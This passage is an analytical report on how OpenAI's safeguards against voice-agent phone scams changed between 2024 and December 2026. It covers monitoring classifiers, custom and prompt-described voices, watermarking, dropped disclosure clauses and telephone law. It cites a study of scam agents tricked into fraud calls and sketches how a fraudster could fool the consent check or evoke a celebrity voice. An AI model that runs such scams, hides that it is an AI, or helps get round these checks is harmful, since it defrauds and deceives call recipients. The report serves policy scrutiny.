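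*Deepfake Phone Scams for Less Than a Dollar a Pop* (Ramesh, 2024) reports that OpenAI did not respond to its publisher's request for comment. TechRadar's *Experts warn some ChatGPT models can be hacked to launch deepfake scams* quotes a statement that OpenAI gave to the security news site BleepingComputer. In it, a spokesperson said that OpenAI was constantly making ChatGPT better at resisting deliberate tricks, and called o1, its newest reasoning model, "our most capable and safest yet". But the Realtime API ran on GPT-4o, so o1's improvements did not protect anyone who received a call like those in the experiment.

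## How the provisions changed from 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI took the Realtime API out of beta on 28 August 2025 with a new speech-to-speech model, gpt-realtime. In the safety section of the announcement, OpenAI promised more on monitoring than it had in the October 2024 launch post.

### Monitoring during the call

At the launch, OpenAI described automated monitoring and human review of flagged material, both of which could happen after a call had ended. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it ran "active classifiers" over Realtime API sessions and could halt conversations that broke its guidelines on harmful content. Halting a conversation would help someone on the phone with a scammer more than reviewing it afterward. OpenAI no longer mentioned human review but probably still used it, because it referred readers to the launch post for its general approach.

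OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), which introduced GPT-Realtime-2 in May, repeats the claim about classifiers. Neither announcement gives figures on how often or how quickly OpenAI halts calls, or how many it halts by mistake. It is also unclear how well a filter for harmful content would catch fraud. A caller who claims to be from a bank and asks for a password says nothing violent or obscene, so a classifier would have to recognise the pattern of the whole conversation.

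The models have become better at the tasks that limited the scam agents of 2024, which often misheard usernames and passwords. OpenAI reported that gpt-realtime recognized strings of letters and digits more accurately in several languages. It also scored 66.5% on a test of function calling, compared with 49.7% for the December 2024 model. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists further improvements in recognizing letters and digits for GPT-Realtime-2.1, released in July 2026. These improvements are meant for order numbers and bookings, but the scam agents would probably succeed more often if the experiment were repeated.

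The end-user identifiers that OpenAI recommends depend on the developer's honesty. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, the identifiers don't carry over between Realtime API sessions, so the developer must send one each time. A fraudulent developer can leave the identifier out or invent a new one for each call.

### GPT-Live

In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT's voice feature with GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. According to the system card, OpenAI checks what the user and the model say as they speak. If it detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation.

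OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 with the latest model behind Advanced Voice Mode on two sets of difficult spoken prompts. One set came from users who had agreed to share their audio, and OpenAI generated the other. Higher scores mean safer responses.

| Category | Advanced Voice Mode, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | Advanced Voice Mode, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
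| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The gains are large in several categories, but the method favours the new model. OpenAI built the test from real prompts, focusing on cases where Advanced Voice Mode had not given ideal responses. A new model that made as many mistakes overall, but on different prompts, would still have scored higher. OpenAI said the drop in the emotional reliance score was not statistically significant.

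These scores measure what the model says, not whose voice it uses. On voice cloning and impersonation, OpenAI reported only that early red teaming, without outside filters on the model, had found GPT-Live "policy-compliant by default", so it concentrated on other risks. Compliance by default would be an improvement on GPT-4o, which occasionally copied a tester's voice. But OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts, and a small test could easily miss a rare failure. For GPT-4o, it had at least published the precision and recall of the output classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) adds that ChatGPT uses predefined voices and has safeguards to stop the model imitating a real person, but does not describe those safeguards.

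GPT-Live reached developers on 10 September 2026 through a separate interface called the Live API. The tests in the system card apply less directly there because developers can have GPT-Live hand difficult work to another company's model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). In ChatGPT, GPT-Live hands that work to OpenAI's own models, and the card relies on their safety training. The announcement covers telephone calls, voices and prices, but not which of ChatGPT's safeguards carry over to the API.

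### Copying a voice with consent

OpenAI first gave a safety reason for the Realtime API's preset voices in August 2025, writing that they "help prevent malicious actors from impersonating others". It began to make exceptions less than four months later, recording support for custom voices "for eligible customers" on 15 December 2025. A week later, Salama (2025) announced "broader access" to them in *Updates for developers building with voice*, on OpenAI's developer blog, which suggests that a few customers had them earlier. The safety section of May 2026 closely follows that of August 2025 but omits the sentence about preset voices, presumably because it was no longer true of every customer.

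An eligible customer makes a custom voice from two recordings. In one, the speaker reads a set phrase, available in 16 languages, stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI making a synthetic model of it. The request fails if the speaker departs from the script. The other recording is a sample for the model to copy. OpenAI limited samples to 30 seconds in August 2026 and had raised the limit to 60 by October. The extra time may make the copy more faithful, but the limit was never much of a safeguard, since Voice Engine needed only 15 seconds. OpenAI warns customers that the model will copy the speaker's pauses and habits as well as their tone.

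Suppose a fraudster finds a one-minute video of a young man talking. It has enough speech to copy his voice, but he never reads OpenAI's phrase, so the fraudster has no consent recording. If the fraudster reads the phrase instead, the system should reject the request because the two voices don't match. But the fraudster might defeat both checks by using another company's cloning software to produce the phrase in the young man's voice. OpenAI's guide describes no test for synthetic speech in the consent recording and gives no error rate for the voice comparison.

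The eligibility requirement is probably a bigger obstacle to this fraudster. Customers have to go through OpenAI's sales team, which should deter someone who wants to stay anonymous, although the guide doesn't give the criteria for eligibility. Each organisation can also make at most 20 voices from recordings. That is enough for a company that wants a brand voice, but not for an app that clones every user's voice. OpenAI had already forbidden Voice Engine's partners to build that kind of app.

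Even genuine consent may not cover how a company later uses the voice. The consent phrase gives OpenAI permission but does not name the customer or the purpose, so an actor who expects their voice to be used for support calls might later hear it selling insurance. Any limits would have to come from the actor's contract or OpenAI's supplementary terms.

A company could also hire an actor who sounds like a celebrity, since the actor can truthfully claim to own the voice. The guide to custom voices doesn't mention the "no-go voice list" that OpenAI proposed in March 2024 for such cases.

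### Describing a voice in words

On 16 October 2026 OpenAI gave all API customers another way to make a voice, prompt-to-voice. The customer describes the voice in up to 2,000 characters, for example "a calm, reassuring adult voice" with an American accent, and the system creates it. The process uses no recording, so there is no consent check. OpenAI's *Create voice* specifies that these voices work only in the Live API, so the Realtime API still offers only presets and voices copied from approved recordings.

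A fraudster would struggle to describe a private person's voice well enough to fool a relative, because a description such as "slightly hoarse and mid-range" fits thousands of people. Famous voices are a greater concern, since the model may have learned what they sound like. OpenAI tells customers not to ask for the voice of a named person, a public figure or a fictional character, and it forbids children's voices. A customer could still describe a celebrity's voice without giving the name and keep trying, since creating a voice is free and each organisation can save up to 100.

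Prompt-to-voice may also help callers who pretend to work for a bank, because they can now choose an accent that suits the bank's customers. Placing calls has also become easier. In 2024, developers needed extra code from a company such as Twilio to make the model dial a number. Since 2 November 2026, any organisation has been able to place calls directly through the Live API, using its own telephone provider. In its instructions, OpenAI covers encryption, the caller's number and a two-hour limit on each call, but does not tell developers to get consent or disclose that the caller is an AI.

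### Watermarks

On 31 July 2026 OpenAI began embedding SynthID, an inaudible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, in the speech its models generate. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that anyone can check an audio file for the watermark by uploading it to a public tool, and that organisations can run the same check from their own software. The watermark covers "supported" audio made through ChatGPT and the API, including GPT-Live. The announcement doesn't name the Realtime API, and OpenAI says elsewhere that coverage can vary by product and model.

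A bank could use the tool to investigate a recorded call. If the tool finds a watermark, the bank learns that the voice came from OpenAI and can report it. If it finds none, the bank learns very little, because the caller may have used another company's model or the recording may have lost the watermark. OpenAI gave no detection rates for audio recorded over a telephone line.

To protect someone during a call, a bank or telephone company would have to check the audio as it arrives. It would need a result within seconds and permission to analyse its customers' conversations.

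### The disclosure rule

In August 2025 OpenAI still told developers to make it clear to end users when they were interacting with AI, unless this was already obvious. On 29 October, OpenAI replaced its separate lists of usage policies for different services with one set for all of them, which omitted the January 2024 disclosure clause. OpenAI's changelog mentions the single set of policies but not disclosure, so the clause may have been lost in the merger without anyone deciding that voice agents no longer needed it.

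The version in effect since 20 November 2026 has no such clause either. It prohibits "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", and the use of a person's voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about whether it is authentic. It also forbids customers to imply that an AI holds professional credentials, so an agent giving medical advice can't pose as a nurse. These bans should cover an agent that claims to be human when someone asks. It is less clear that they cover an agent that never says whether it is human, as in OpenAI's strawberry demonstration, where the agent told the shop assistant nothing false.

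The contracts restore the disclosure duty for only some voices. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement has no disclosure clause but binds customers to the usage policies, the service terms and a policy on sharing and publishing content. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, require customers who use prompt-to-voice to disclose clearly that the speech is AI-generated, and to hold their end users to the same rule. They also require customers to follow the documentation for every API they use, so an instruction in one of OpenAI's guides can become binding.

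| Type of voice | Who can use it | Where it works | Check on consent | Express duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset | All API customers | Realtime API and Live API | OpenAI supplies the voice | Stated in announcements, absent from the usage policies |
| Copied from a recording | Eligible customers | Realtime API and Live API | Set phrase and matching speaker | None in the service terms, but supplementary terms apply |
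| Described in words | All API customers | Live API only | None | Yes, in the service terms |

The guides are inconsistent about disclosure. The custom voices guide tells developers who create a voice from a written description to "tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated", but does not repeat this for voices copied from recordings. In August 2026, the text-to-speech guide still stated that the usage policies required disclosure, ten months after OpenAI had removed the clause. On 6 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down the models covered by that guide, and it is directing their users to the Realtime API. The telephone guide's sample instructions for that API read "You are Alex, a friendly concierge for Example Corp." The sample greeting thanks the caller and offers help without mentioning AI.

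A developer who uses a preset voice in the Realtime API, as every developer did in October 2024, therefore has the least explicit duty to disclose the AI. OpenAI repeated the disclosure rule in its May 2026 announcement, but the Services Agreement does not list announcements among the policies that bind customers. A developer who ignored the rule could argue that they had not broken the contract. OpenAI could answer that hiding the AI was deceit, and the agreement allows it to suspend customers who violate its policies.

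The announcements of 2025 and 2026 also protect fewer people than the January 2024 clause did, because they refer only to "end users". The Services Agreement defines an end user as someone who accesses OpenAI's services through the customer's account or uses the customer's application. That definition arguably leaves out a shop assistant who answers an AI agent's call.

The exception for obvious cases has also become harder to apply. GPT-Live says "mhmm" while the other person is talking and waits when they pause. Yelp, which uses it to answer restaurants' phones, told OpenAI that callers now speak in fuller, more natural sentences. Callers may find GPT-Live easier to use, but some may not realise they are talking to a machine. An honest developer can easily avoid this problem by having the agent introduce itself as an AI. OpenAI advertised gpt-realtime as better at reading required statements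 word for word.

Some laws apply regardless of OpenAI's policies. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled on 8 February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. SignalWire's *TCPA*, a telephone software company's guide for its customers, explains that this puts live AI agents under the existing restrictions on robocalls. Those restrictions mainly concern consent and identifying the business that is calling, and the ruling did not add a duty to say that the voice is an AI. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It applies to online communication, so it may not cover an ordinary phone call. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the closest to OpenAI's old rule. As adopted in 2024,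 it requires providers, from 2 August 2026, to design AI systems so that people interacting with them know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
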